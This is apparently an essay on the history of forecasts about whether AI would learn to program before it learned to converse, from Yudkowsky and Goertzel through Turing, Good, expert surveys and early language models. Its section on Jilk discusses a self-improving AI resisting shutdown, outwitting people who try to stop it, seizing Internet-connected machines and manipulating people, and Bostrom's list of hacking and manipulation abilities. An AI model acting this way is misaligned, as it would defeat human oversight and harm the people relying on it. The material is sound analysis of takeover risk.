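| Understanding code | Changes code without changing the algorithm, like an optimizing compiler | Changes algorithms to fit simple beliefs about what the code is for | Connects simple measures of usefulness to particular algorithms, and can invent and test new ones | Connects an idea of intelligence to its own thinking and its own code, and can invent new mental processes |
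| Self-improvement | Applies fixed routines until they run out | Searches for more improvements, at a steeply rising cost in computing | Always has many possible improvements in view, though only the programmers open up new kinds | Sometimes becomes smart enough through its own changes to see new kinds of improvement |
| Human-driven against AI-driven improvement | Helps no more than an ordinary compiler | Improves a few components without speeding up the project much | Does a significant share of the work, while the programmers supply nearly all the creativity | Makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, who are better at it or have more time |
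| Overall intelligence | Tool-level: does what programmers specify, or learns in one domain | Prehuman: a whole mind of sorts, but without a significant part of human intelligence | Infrahuman: like a human mind in basic character, but substantially inferior | None |

Yudkowsky's example for the second epoch of understanding is a stack, a store of data from which a program always removes the newest item first. One programmer might keep the items side by side in memory, and another might scatter them and store with each item the location of the next. The two programs look different but serve the same purpose. In 2002, Yudkowsky thought no existing AI could work this out for itself.

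He described the second epoch of self-improvement as exponential investment for linear improvement. If the first improvement takes an hour of computing and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, the eleventh takes 1,024 hours, or about six weeks. An AI at this point can keep getting better for a while, but more computing power will not make it a different kind of system.

Yudkowsky warned that an AI able to invent an algorithm may not be able to invent a good one. An AI in the third epoch of understanding might design a new way to search its memory and find that the programmers' version works better. Even in the fourth epoch, its inventions might not improve on what it already has. An AI could therefore rank high on the scale for understanding code and still contribute little to the project.

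The scales stop before the AI equals its programmers. Yudkowsky acknowledged the gap and wrote that the field treated the subject as taboo. He added that the obvious next epochs are one in which the AI contributes about as much as the humans and one in which it contributes more. On the self-improvement scale, the missing step is a point beyond which progress continues without human programmers.

Conversation appears only on the scale for overall intelligence, where an infrahuman AI must be able to communicate at least in a primitive way, or to learn to. Yudkowsky also allowed that an infrahuman AI might excel in a few domains for which it had special senses. An AI that beat human programmers could therefore be one that people could already talk to, and that struck them in conversation as a real but limited mind. He also suggested that a sense for code might let an AI with "relatively primitive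 general intelligence" outdo human programmers, which leaves open whether this could happen even earlier, in an AI that could not communicate at all.

### Words as labels for concepts

The same paper gives a reason to expect human language to come late even if code isn't especially easy for an AI. Yudkowsky divided a mind into five levels, each dependent on the one before: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. A mind forms concepts from what it perceives, combines them into thoughts, and deliberates through sequences of thoughts. His standard example of a thought is a sentence, in which the words call up concepts and the grammar determines how they combine into a mental image.

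He asked readers to picture a triangular light bulb. He saw a pyramid with the bulb on its square base, and his mind had already rounded the edges because sharp glass is dangerous. The solid shape and smooth edges come from what a person knows about triangles, bulbs and broken glass, not from the words. An AI without that knowledge would have only two labels to put together.

On this view, an AI that knows about billiard balls and program code can think about them in sentence-like structures. To talk with people, it would also need many of the concepts that people talk about, but it would not need a wholly separate faculty of language, because it already thinks by arranging concepts into sentences. Conversation would come late mainly because the AI's experience is narrow.

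Yudkowsky scorned attempts to skip the lower levels by building semantic networks, in which programmers record knowledge as links between symbols such as "hamburger" and "food". He argued that if someone randomly renamed every symbol, nobody could tell which had meant "hamburger" and which "chair". He cited the philosopher Stevan Harnad, who compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary.

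The argument is persuasive for a small network but less clear for a huge body of ordinary writing, where the renamed symbol for "hamburger" would regularly appear near different words than the renamed symbol for "chair". Those patterns might be enough to tell the two apart, though a further argument would be needed to show that a machine that had learned them understood either word. How late conversation should come depends heavily on whether text can supply concepts this way, and Yudkowsky's theory assumed that concepts had to come from the senses.

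### How strong the forecast was

In *Levels of Organization*, Yudkowsky treated general intelligence as a prerequisite of seed AI, so the code-first forecast did not mean that a simple program could rewrite itself until it became intelligent. He wrote that recursive self-improvement was "not a cheap way to achieve AI". A system without significant intelligence would remain in the first epoch of understanding code forever, only as an optimizing compiler. He allowed one exception in theory, because evolution produced general intelligence without having any. The possibility disturbed him, since he could not see how to give such a process human morals.

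He also did not think that skill at programming would let an AI take over most of the work on itself. He wrote that programming might not even be most of the work of building an AI, because much of the effort would go into leading it to form certain concepts and have certain experiences. Early on, the programmers would still set its measures of success, and they would probably have to explain to it what each part was for. Such an AI needs some communication with people from the start, although a formal notation might be enough.

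Subject to these conditions, the three accounts support a moderate forecast that an AI with some general intelligence would become useful at programming, and might surpass people at it, while still falling well short of them in conversation. Yudkowsky presented surpassing people at programming only as a possibility, and he gave no probabilities. The forecast also applies most directly to an AI built as he recommended, with a sense for code and a small simulated world to learn from.

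His claim in the email to Goertzel, that understanding of code would be well ahead "at any given point", is much stronger. It rules out any period in which the AI could answer simple questions but could not yet program, while the plans allow one. An AI that handled simple questions first would therefore contradict only the email. An AI that could discuss philosophy competently before it could do useful work on a program would contradict both the email and the plans.

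## Why others expected language to come first

Goertzel accepted that an AI has close access to its source code, but he doubted that this would help it much. In his reply to Yudkowsky on 23 June 2002, he argued that programming takes harder thinking than conversation, and that programmers learn much of their craft from other people. In 2017, David Jilk, of the company eCortex, proposed a similar order for a different reason. He argued that an AI could not keep improving itself for long without human knowledge, which people have mostly stored in language.

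### Long inferences and short ones

Goertzel wrote that most people can't code because coding "involves very complex inferences". He thought conversation requires broad knowledge and experience, but that the thinking is "mostly relatively simple". If a colleague arrives at work and says, "I left my umbrella on the bus, and now look at me," a listener has to know what umbrellas are for, what rain does to clothes, and that a bus drives away with anything left on it. The listener can then conclude in a step or two that she is wet.

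In Goertzel's contrasting example, every man owns a dog "whom every girl likes to call by a special pet name". Such sentences are rare in English, he wrote, but similar constructions are commonplace in programs. Take three men with one dog each, and four girls. If each girl makes up her own name for each dog, there may be 12 names. If the girls agree on a name for each dog, there are at most three. In the notation of logic, where ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is", the two readings differ only in the order of the last two terms:

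- ∀ man ∃ dog ∀ girl ∃ name: the name can vary from girl to girl.
- ∀ man ∃ dog ∃ name ∀ girl: all the girls use the same name.

A listener doesn't have to settle the matter, but a programmer who has to store the names must choose between one slot for each dog and one for each pairing of a dog and a girl. Long programs contain many choices like this, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones. If she gets each step right 99% of the time, and her mistakes are independent, she will complete five steps without an error about 95% of the time, but 200 steps only about 13% of the time.

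All this explains why programming is hard for people, but it may not be hard for machines. Three months before the exchange, Goertzel (2002), in *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification*, imagined a person with a brain chip who could multiply 1,757,775,555 by 466,464,444 in a tenth of a second. An ordinary computer can do that easily. A compiler also tracks dependencies in programs far too long for anyone to hold in mind.

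Goertzel conceded in June that an AI might handle complex logical constructions more easily than people do. He still thought that coding required more advanced mental habits, such as knowing how to analyze a problem and translate it into a different one. This is a better argument than the one about the dog, because it would hold even for a machine that never made a mistake in logic.

Conversation is simple mainly for people, who already know everyday facts, such as what umbrellas are for. A machine needs an enormous number of these facts, and in 2002 nobody had a good way to supply them. Goertzel's claim that source code is far more complicated than human language is also wrong if it refers to the notation. A compiler applies the whole grammar of a programming language without error, and linguists have no comparably complete grammar of English. The claim is more plausible if it refers to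 what programs do.

The forecast is easier to accept because he only required the AI to talk well enough for people to understand and teach it. He expected its English to seem "alien and non-human" for a long time, because it is harder for an intelligence to simulate another than to be itself.

### What programmers learn from each other

Mental habits matter in programming because there are far too many possible programs to try them all. In his March paper, Goertzel described an idealized AI that searches through every program up to some great length and adopts a simple one that would have served its goals well in the past. It could be written in a few hundred lines of code, but he called its demands on memory and processing "absurdly severe". A text of only 37 characters is about 300 bits, and there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ different 300-bit strings, more than the usual estimates of the number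 of atoms in the observable universe. Genetic programming, which breeds new programs from the best earlier ones, searches more selectively. But it took days on moderately complex problems, and Goertzel thought "millennia might be an optimistic estimate" for driving a real system toward complex goals.

People avoid most of this search by copying one another. Yudkowsky was not sure that people learn thought-patterns, "whatever those are", from other humans. Goertzel replied by asking how Yudkowsky would approach a complex theorem, if not with strategies from proofs he had read. For example, a standard proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction supposes that it is and derives a contradiction. Textbooks seldom explain when to try this, but students who have read enough such proofs start trying it.

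Goertzel thought programmers learn the same way, from other people's code, their own experience, and working with experienced colleagues. Without the reading and the collaboration, he wrote, learning to code would be "a LOT slower", because learners would have to invent all their habits. Yudkowsky's point about quick experiments only partly answers this. An experiment can show that a program is slow without showing how to design a better one. An AI that had never met the idea of sorting a list by splitting it in half might test thousands of small changes to a slow sorting program without discovering that method.

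This is Goertzel's strongest argument, but it supports learning from people more directly than learning language first. A machine might study a million programs and pick up their authors' habits without understanding anything those authors said. The case for learning language first also depends on the premise that much of what makes a program intelligible lies outside its instructions, in the comments, the variable names, and the request the program was supposed to satisfy.

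Goertzel's own project relied on that addition. In *Experiential Interactive Learning with Novamente*, Goertzel (2004) explained that his team wanted to teach its AI a working knowledge of English and how to improve the source code of its own algorithms for cognition, perception and action. Understanding English was "a critical part" of the plan for teaching it to modify itself, and learning to describe complicated procedures would in turn improve its English.

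Under the plan, teachers would write a plain English description above every line of a program. The plan's example is a program that computes the factorial of a number j, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to j. One line makes a counter run from 1 to j, but the description above it gives the range as 1 to 9, or "equivalently" 1 to j+1. The first range is right only if j is 9, and the second, taken literally, goes one step too far. A human reader would barely notice this slip in an informal document, but it illustrates Yudkowsky's case for code well, since an AI could run the loop and find out what the counter does, but could not find the mistake by rereading the English.

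Novamente would first need to know what the words referred to. Goertzel thought prepositions were especially hard to teach without a shared environment, so he planned lessons in a simulated world. One person would act as the teacher and another as a model student, a method animal psychologists had used with parrots. The teacher would say "Novababy walked toward the wall" and then ask the student where Novababy had walked. Later, to get the AI to fetch a red object from another room, the teachers could let it experiment, tell it the steps in English, or write part of the program themselves. They would then ask it to explain the program and would correct its explanation.

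In this plan, the AI learns simple programming and English together, and only deep changes to its own code come later. That matches Goertzel's 2002 forecast. His March paper had arranged a system in layers, from the hardware through the operating system and the programming language to the AI program and its easily changed parts. Learning new procedures affects the top layer, while rewriting source code happens further down, where he expected the system to "transform itself into something entirely different than it once was". He also thought such rewriting would eventually be unavoidable, because a physical system that never changed its basic components would reach a limit.

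Goertzel (2007) kept to this order. He described Novamente's future in stages adapted from the child psychologist Jean Piaget, and placed an AI's complete modification of its own mind after the last stage. Novamente was still at the infantile stage, so it had not yet tested his forecast.

### Jilk's argument from the record of human knowledge

An intelligence explosion, as Jilk (2017), in *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence*, used the term, is a sequence of AIs in which each one builds a more intelligent successor or a better version of itself. Jilk wanted to know what such a sequence would need in order to continue without people's help and against their wishes. His main argument has five steps:

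1. Each AI in the sequence must be able to design and build its successor without human assistance. Otherwise people could end the process by withholding it.
2. This takes a large part of what humans know. Better chips require quantum mechanics and long experience with materials and manufacturing, and software that acts in the world requires a good representation of the world.
3. Outside people's heads, this knowledge is mainly in words, diagrams, and working tools and machines.
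4. Words and diagrams are useless to a system that lacks the concepts behind them. A tool alone seldom reveals its purpose or how somebody made it.
5. An AI without a humanlike grasp of concepts and language would therefore have to rediscover much of human knowledge, and this would take far too long for an explosion.

Jilk called the missing ability a conceptual-linguistic faculty. It connects words, which are separate symbols, to "semantic contents", which are graded and overlapping traces of experience. The connection works in both directions. Someone who passes a bank thinks of the word "bank", and someone who hears the word may recall the echo in an old marble lobby or a mortgage payment that is due. Jilk thought the AI might use this faculty only as a tool, and he did not require it to work like a brain or to do most of its thinking this way.

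The fourth step is the main part of his argument, and he illustrates it with the speed of light. He imagines an AI that has all the equations of known physics and a thorough written explanation of them. The speed of light appears throughout, so the AI has to know what light is. Someone could show it the sun, lightning, fire and reflections, but it would have to generalize from these to cases it had not seen. It would also need to understand the instruments that produce light and measure its speed, recognize their parts under varying conditions, and picture how they work. The explanation uses words for all these things, but other books, including poetry, use the same words less carefully. A programmer could type in the speed, 299,792,458 meters per second, but the AI would have the same trouble with "meter" and "second".

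Jilk estimated that humans needed about 100,000 years to get from brains like ours to the verge of AI. He expected a machine to be quicker, but it would still have to learn how objects move, make tools, and find and refine minerals before it could produce a semiconductor. It also would not know in advance that it needed one. He thought practice in a simulated world would be of limited help, because simulations leave out most of what makes the real world difficult. He saw no evidence for a huge shortcut but could not rule one out.

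Jilk's second argument was that an AI defending itself must predict how people will try to shut the process down, and people can be devious. In the Second World War, the Allies hid the fact that they had broken the German Enigma code. Jilk thought an AI that knew people only through statistics of their past behavior would fall for a similar deception. The argument also applies to an AI that finds a shortcut, since it would have skipped most of what humans know and left gaps for them to exploit.

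### A self-improver confined to software

The obvious exception is an AI that improves only its own software and never deals with anything outside the computer. Jilk agreed that such an AI would not need to learn about the physical world. But it would also have no effect on that world, so nobody would need to worry about it, and it could not obtain more computing power than people had given it. With Internet access, it might take over any machines it could reach. Jilk thought the damage could be devastating without threatening human survival, and that the process would stop there unless people cooperated or the AI manipulated them. He also thought it extravagant to assume that a system without language could find its way around the Internet.

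Jilk's argument is a reasonable answer to his own question, which was about danger, but it doesn't settle which ability comes first. An AI that learned to program and improved itself for a while inside a closed computer, before it understood any English, would match the code-first forecast, and Jilk did not argue that this was impossible. He noted the great promise of systems that generate their own training in narrow or purely symbolic domains, and cited a program that had mastered Go without human knowledge.

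Such an AI might also acquire language partway through. Jilk held that a sustained intelligence explosion requires language, but the AI could still improve without language early on, until it was capable enough to learn it. In that case code would come first, then language, then the explosion, and both Jilk and Yudkowsky would be right.

How far an AI could progress in such a period depends on what it can test itself against, and an isolated computer offers little besides mathematics, games and code. Jilk's argument makes it likely that this period would end, but doesn't establish how soon. The argument barely applies to ordinary programming ability.

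### Language as a warning sign

Jilk thought that an intelligence explosion required a conceptual-linguistic faculty, so he called progress toward such a faculty a harbinger of superintelligence, by which he meant an AI able to sustain an explosion and resist human control. This progress might give people some warning. Even after engineers had built the faculty, the AI would need time to fill it with concepts by interacting with the world and with people, who could meanwhile assess the AI and perhaps stop it.

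He did not want anyone to rely on conversation alone, since builders can engineer a system to pass a conversational test. He wanted investigators to examine the mechanism too, checking whether words call up the right meanings, whether perceptions call up words, and whether both respond to context. He also wanted them to test whether the system can flexibly apply what it has read in the physical world.

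This warning is questionable because a requirement can be met long before the thing that requires it exists. Jilk himself wrote that the faculty was by no means sufficient, and that an AI would also need a drive to build successors and perhaps a way to handle objects. Calling superintelligence "imminent" once the faculty appears assumes that everything else is comparatively easy or already done. He gave no detailed argument for that assumption, but it is understandable, since he argued that the faculty itself was a great challenge that would take one or more scientific breakthroughs.

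Language models held fluent conversations by 2023, but in the summer of 2026 Anthropic wrote that fully self-improving systems still did not exist. If fluent conversation was the signal, it came at least three years early. Jilk could answer that those models lacked the faculty he had described, and that this was why he wanted people to look beyond conversation. But the same models were already making good use of human knowledge, which weakens this defense.

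### What neither man foresaw

When Yudkowsky doubted that an AI could absorb patterns of thought from a record of human statements, Goertzel replied that Novamente's general mechanism for learning procedures would handle it "with appropriate parameter settings". Yudkowsky had some reason to be unconvinced, since the method that later worked on a large scale was training a neural network to predict text.

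A model can better predict the next line of a proof if it detects that the author has assumed the opposite of what she wants to show. It can therefore learn this strategy even if nobody has named it, and it can learn programmers' habits the same way. Goertzel similarly expected an AI to learn things from people's work that those people could not fully put into words.

Goertzel expected it to happen through lessons, however. If a teacher made one ten-word remark to Novamente every five seconds for eight hours a day, a year of lessons would contain about 21 million words, the equivalent of roughly 260 books of 80,000 words. He may have been right that lessons in a shared world are the best way to teach a preposition, but they could never have supplied the breadth of knowledge that he thought conversation required.

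Goertzel had also expected convincing imitation of a human speaker to come late. Language models learn it first, because pretraining rewards them for continuing text as its human author did. A model can sound like a person while it still fails at things that any person can do. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) called the success of these models "a genuine black swan event" and said they did quite a few things that many experts had expected only from AI with overall human-level competence. He still didn't think that gradually improving such models would lead to human-level AI, and he counted their minimal grounding of symbols among their weaknesses.

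Grounding is also the part of Jilk's argument that the new models challenge most. He held that semantic contents develop through perception and movement. Like Yudkowsky, he thought that a system that only connects symbols to each other, such as the hand-built knowledge base Cyc, does not understand them. He cited Landauer and Dumais's 1997 work on latent semantic analysis, which learns the relations between words from the statistics of text, to support the point that words can activate other words, and semantic contents other semantic contents. He did not consider how much a machine might learn from text alone.

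Goertzel later told Info-Tech that he had made about ten Python programs before breakfast by "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and a model writes it. He was testing versions of his own AI algorithm, and he estimated that each program would once have taken him half a day. This is one enthusiast's estimate for quick prototypes, but his account is evidence that a model can turn an English description into useful research code.

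Some part of Jilk's account must be wrong. If models trained mainly on text have a conceptual-linguistic faculty, an AI can acquire one without the experience of perception and movement that he thought it needed. If they don't, an AI can use a good deal of recorded human knowledge without one, and the fourth step of his argument is too strong. His point that an AI gains enormously from what people have already written down holds in both cases. His point about grounding may also hold for work such as making chips, where a system has to deal with materials and machines as well as descriptions of them.

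## What other forecasters expected, from 1950 to 2022

Few people argued about the order as directly as Yudkowsky and Goertzel did. Other writers on intelligent machines mostly asked different questions, such as whether a machine can think or whether it could become dangerous. Some still implied an order, by giving dates for both kinds of skill or treating one as a condition for the other, but they did not agree on it. Alan Turing's remarks of 1950 lean toward code coming first, and I. J. Good's of 1965 lean toward language. The machine learning researchers who answered a survey in 2016 expected the automation of AI research to come very late.

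### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing proposed the imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes of conversation.

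Turing expected machines to work on programs much sooner than he expected them to converse. Critics had claimed that a machine could never be the subject of its own thought. Turing replied that a machine could help to write its own programs, predict the effects of changes to its own structure, and modify its programs after observing the results of its behavior. He called these "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams". At face value, the two passages put self-modification decades ahead of conversation, which is roughly what Yudkowsky predicted half a century later.

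However, Turing's reply requires very little of the machine. A program that times two versions of a sorting routine and keeps the faster one has modified itself to serve a purpose better, but nobody would call it a programmer. Turing was answering a philosophical objection, and he never compared the difficulty of programming with that of talking.

Turing's own plan for winning the imitation game did not rely on machines that program. He thought the game would take no more than about a billion binary digits of storage, and he could write about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working every day for fifty years would produce about 1.1 billion digits, which is enough if they throw nothing away. Turing wanted a faster method, so he proposed writing a fairly simple program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. Someone who believed in seed AI might instead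 have handed the programming to the machine.

Part of this education would use rewards and punishments, but Turing saw that they convey very little. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the pupil can't receive more bits of information than the number of rewards and punishments. A teacher who gave one every five seconds for eight hours a day would convey at most 5,760 bits a day, or about 720 characters of ordinary computer text, roughly a paragraph. Turing remarked that a child learning a poem this way, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore.

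The child machine therefore needed a language early on, so that its teacher could give it orders. Turing suggested that this language might be symbolic, which is far easier for a machine than English. Some of the orders would concern the machine's own reasoning, such as not to use a slower method once it has proved another quicker. The teacher might supply some of these rules, and the machine might arrive at others by generalizing from experience.

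Turing's order was a formal language first, modest improvements to the machine's own methods next, and human conversation last. This is close to the seed AI plans, and like Goertzel, Turing put instruction before serious self-improvement. He was undecided about where to begin. Many people favored an abstract activity such as chess, but researchers could also give the machine the best sense organs available and teach it to understand and speak English by pointing at things and naming them. Turing thought they should try both.

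### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Irving John Good, a British statistician, originated the idea that self-improving machines would cause an intelligence explosion. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better ones, which would start the explosion. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

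Good is much clearer than Turing about language. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would have to handle ordinary language "with great facility", or be able to learn to. Its instructor could then teach it quickly, and later it could teach the instructor. He also thought it very possible that scientific imagination depends on natural language, or on something closer to it than to formal logic.

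Good estimated that a person can't learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime. An instructor who gave the machine one statement every ten seconds, for eight hours a day, would need about nine and a half years to get through that many, which is why fast teaching mattered. Without a shared ordinary language, the instructor would also have to translate every statement into the machine's notation first.

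Another of Good's reasons for building a machine that understands what sentences mean was that storing meanings takes less memory than storing wordings. Suppose people can express each idea in a hundred ways, and the machine has to record that two ideas are connected. If it stores only wordings, it has to link every version of one idea to every version of the other, which takes 10,000 links instead of the single link it would need if it stored meanings. The figure of a hundred was a pure guess, but the saving is large for any similar number. Since recalling a fact usually involves having several other facts in mind, Good expected the saving to be as important for a machine as for a person.

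He expected the machine to contain a very large artificial neural network. He believed that the network could learn what words mean through positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does, without anyone first having to solve the theory of meaning. This was closer to how later language models were built than almost anything in the seed AI literature, although those models learn language mainly by predicting text.

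All this makes Good an early supporter of language first, but his order follows partly from his definition. His machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including conversation, so it can already talk when his explosion starts. The code-first forecast is about a lesser machine, brilliant at designing machines and poor at everything else, which his definition excludes. Good also did not imagine self-improvement mainly as rewriting code. When he discussed a machine that refused to design its own replacement, he said it could still improve itself beyond recognition "by acquiring new equipment".

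### Voss and the costly sideshow

A third opinion among people trying to build an AGI in 2002 was that both language and self-redesign should wait. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, described the prototype his company, Adaptive A.I., was developing. He wanted to reproduce the learning ability of an animal first. The system would perceive patterns in a small virtual world, group them into concepts, and learn how to act on them. He thought the difference between a higher animal and a human was fairly small, and that the hard part was reaching the robust conceptual learning of an ape or a young child. He called it "a costly sideshow" to work on language, formal logic or robots before then.

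Voss used the term seed AI for his approach, and he divided self-improvement into two phases. In the first, programmers supply the basic skills, and the system uses them to acquire a large amount of specific knowledge. The second begins once the system is intelligent enough, and understands its own design well enough, to improve that design deliberately. Like Yudkowsky, he considered it an advantage that a machine can inspect its own internal data and read its own specifications, but he didn't expect the machine to benefit from this early.

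Voss did not say whether the system would learn to program before it learned to talk. His list of later developments includes language, introspection, logic and other problem-solving methods, but he called it partial and did not arrange it as a timetable. Some use of words would come much earlier. In one planned test, a trainer controls the system's movable eye by voice, and the system learns to name at least a hundred objects. This is closer to training a dog than to holding a conversation, and Voss himself compared another test, in which the system learns to obey commands, to dog training.

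Like Yudkowsky, Voss delayed language because he thought words need concepts drawn from perception. He counted attempts to get meaningful conversation from "an isolated network of symbols" among the field's expensive disappointments. But Yudkowsky thought code could itself be something for the AI to perceive, while Voss chose scenes, sounds and mazes. If perception comes first, the order of later skills depends heavily on what the designer gives the machine to perceive.

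Voss also roughly estimated how many people worked on such questions. Of everyone in AI, he wrote, 80% did not believe in general intelligence. Of the rest, 80% thought a human-level machine was impossible or very distant, 80% of the remainder worked on specialized systems for commercial or academic reasons, and 80% of those still left had a poor conceptual framework. That leaves 16 people in every 10,000. He admitted this was a caricature, but it helps explain why so few researchers expressed an opinion about the order in which a self-improving AI would learn things.

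### Writers on risk

By the late 2000s, people who worried about self-improving AI were arguing mainly about how suddenly it would happen. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this on a blog in 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which owns a set of tools useful for improving one another. It keeps its improvements secret and plans to keep making them until it can take over most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan could work.

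Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer whose team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone that computers could help people build better computer tools, and led a skilled team that tried to do this. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, and that a small group is unlikely to have them all.

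The opening posts are about the speed of improvement and do not rank programming against language, but Hanson's point affects the order indirectly. If he was right, an AI that could program before it could do anything else would still lack most of the insights it needed to improve itself quickly, because they would be spread among a great many people. It would have to get them from those people, and language is the obvious way. Yudkowsky answered that one should also consider "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. A better mouse helps an engineer only a little in designing the next mouse, while an AI that improves its own design uses the improved design immediately. On this view, an early lead in programming could be a sufficient starting point.

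Nick Bostrom came closer to the code-first forecast in *Superintelligence* (2014). He listed several abilities that could make an AI very powerful, including hacking, technological research, social manipulation and intelligence amplification. Intelligence amplification includes programming AI, and an AI that has this ability can use it to acquire the others. An AI could therefore excel at designing AI before it becomes persuasive.

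This claim about what such an AI could do is compatible with an AI that gains social skill first, or both at once. Bostrom also suggested that an AI able to understand human language as well as an adult could probably do everything else that human intelligence can do, or come very close. If so, AI would gain full command of language late, at about the same time as full command of programming. He therefore had less reason than Yudkowsky to expect a long period in which an AI could program brilliantly but barely talk.

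The order in which abilities arrive matters much less in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by the engineer K. Eric Drexler. He argued that AI research consists of many different tasks that developers can automate one at a time with separate services, and that people were wrong to picture a single AI that rewrites itself. For example, one service might find bugs in training software while another searches the research literature for useful methods. Whichever comes first, both save researchers time, and the resulting progress produces better services without either service changing itself.

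Drexler's picture removes the assumption, which Yudkowsky and Goertzel shared, that all the relevant abilities have to develop inside one mind. The question of their order partly remains, because some services depend on others. For example, a service that writes software from an English request has to understand the request.

### What machine learning researchers expected

The people discussed so far were a few unusual thinkers. The best evidence of what the wider field expected comes from a survey conducted in May and June 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the results. The team invited all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 responded. Each estimated how likely AI was to reach certain levels by certain dates. The team combined these estimates and reported the year in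 which the probability reached 50%.

The respondents expected AI to outperform people at translation by 2024, writing high-school essays by 2026, retail work by 2031, and writing a bestselling book by 2049. They gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years, by 2061.

Grace and colleagues also asked when machines could take over particular jobs, and sorted the answers by the region where respondents had taken their first degree. For AI researchers, the median was 80 years among respondents from Europe, 109 among those from Asia and about 124 among those from North America, which correspond to dates between 2096 and 2140. For retail salespeople, who have to talk to customers all day, the medians were between 10 and about 20 years. In every region, the median for retail sales was at least sixty years earlier than the median for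 AI research.

This agrees with the language-first forecast. It is hard to know how much to trust the dates, though, because the answers are inconsistent. If machines can do every task by 2061, they can do AI research by 2061. When respondents were asked about all occupations instead of all tasks, the combined answer rose from 45 years to 122, although the two questions are logically similar. Respondents from Asia expected machines to be able to do every job in about 104 years, five years sooner than they expected them to be able to do the job of an AI researcher.

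The order is more believable than the dates. The respondents also expected AI research to be automated much later than other skilled work such as surgery, for which the same question gave medians of 31 to 46 years. Perhaps they understood the difficulty of their own job better than that of surgery. They may also have been reluctant to imagine a machine doing their job. They did not expect AI to get good at AI research early and then pick up everything else. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would become vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of matching them was 10%.

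A table in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) allows a direct comparison between forecasts for ordinary programming and forecasts for language. It lists small groups of researchers' estimates of how many years it would take for AI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching each milestone. Twenty-six researchers gave estimates for human-level translation, and 17 for writing code in Python, a widely used programming language.

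| Chance of reaching the milestone | Translation, median years | Python code, median years | Translation, mean years | Python code, mean years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 3 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 7 | 10 | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| 90% | 15 | 20 | 21.8 | 21.6 |

The median forecasts for a 50% chance put language three years before code, while the means put code first by about seven months. The difference depends on very few people. If one respondent had answered 10 years for translation instead of 40, the longest answer given, the mean would have fallen to about 9.6 years and language would have come first again. The median for transcribing human speech, another language task, was 10 years, the same as for Python code.

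These researchers seem to have expected the two skills at about the same time. They saw no sign that code came naturally to machines, or that programming had to wait until a machine had mastered language. However, none of these tasks is a conversation. A system can translate or transcribe a sentence without being able to reply to it, so the comparison is weaker evidence of when they expected machines to talk with people than the forecast for the job of retail salesperson.

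### What Yudkowsky and Goertzel took back

Yudkowsky later wrote that he considered everything he had produced up to and including 2002 completely obsolete. By date, this includes the work in which he had made the code-first forecast: *The Plan to Singularity*, the essay on the codic cortex and the June 2002 email to Goertzel. He no longer thought the theory in *Levels of Organization* was useful for building an AI from scratch, but he still found it a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved.

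Language models did not influence that second judgment. Yudkowsky wrote it before the book containing the paper was published in 2007, so he gave up on the design long before anyone could compare the forecast with a machine that talked. He also judged the writings as a whole rather than the order of abilities, and the five premises he sent to Goertzel can be true even if the design fails.

Goertzel was less wrong about the order, since he had expected language first. The "black swan" he acknowledged in 2023 was about the method, since language models succeeded without the grounded lessons he had planned for Novamente. Voss and Yudkowsky had also planned to rely on grounding. The three designers disagreed about what should come first, but none of them planned to begin with a large collection of text.

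## The order in which the abilities arrived

In June 2020 OpenAI gave outside developers access to GPT-3, a language model trained mostly on web text. It could converse about almost anything, although it often contradicted itself, and developers soon used it for chat programs and interactive stories. It was much weaker at programming. Users got it to write short pieces of code for web pages, but it solved none of 164 small Python exercises when OpenAI ran tests on its answers.

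Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained further on public code, solved 28.8% of the same exercises with one attempt at each. In June 2021 it began to power GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests the next few lines while a programmer types. Useful help with programming therefore arrived about a year after useful conversation. GPT-3's failure on the exercises also matters, because Yudkowsky's forecast was about the development of a single AI, and GPT-3 was a single system that could talk before it could program.

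OpenAI's public release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a poor marker for the first useful conversation. ChatGPT was better at dialogue than earlier models and reached far more people, but those models could already converse, if roughly. ChatGPT also wrote code from the day of its release, so that date cannot show that either ability came first. Counting conversation only from then would erase its lead over programming, because Copilot had come out 17 months earlier.

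The year 2020 is a fairer date for conversation than 2011, when Apple's Siri answered routine questions. People kept using Siri, and counting it would give language a lead of ten years. But Siri could handle only the kinds of request its engineers had anticipated, and it could not hold an open-ended exchange.

### Passing for a person

ChatGPT was useful well before its underlying model could convincingly imitate a human. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports results from a public online version of Turing's imitation game. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, passed as human in 20% of its games, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, passed in 22%. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, passed in 49.7% with the best set of instructions, and real people passed in 66%.

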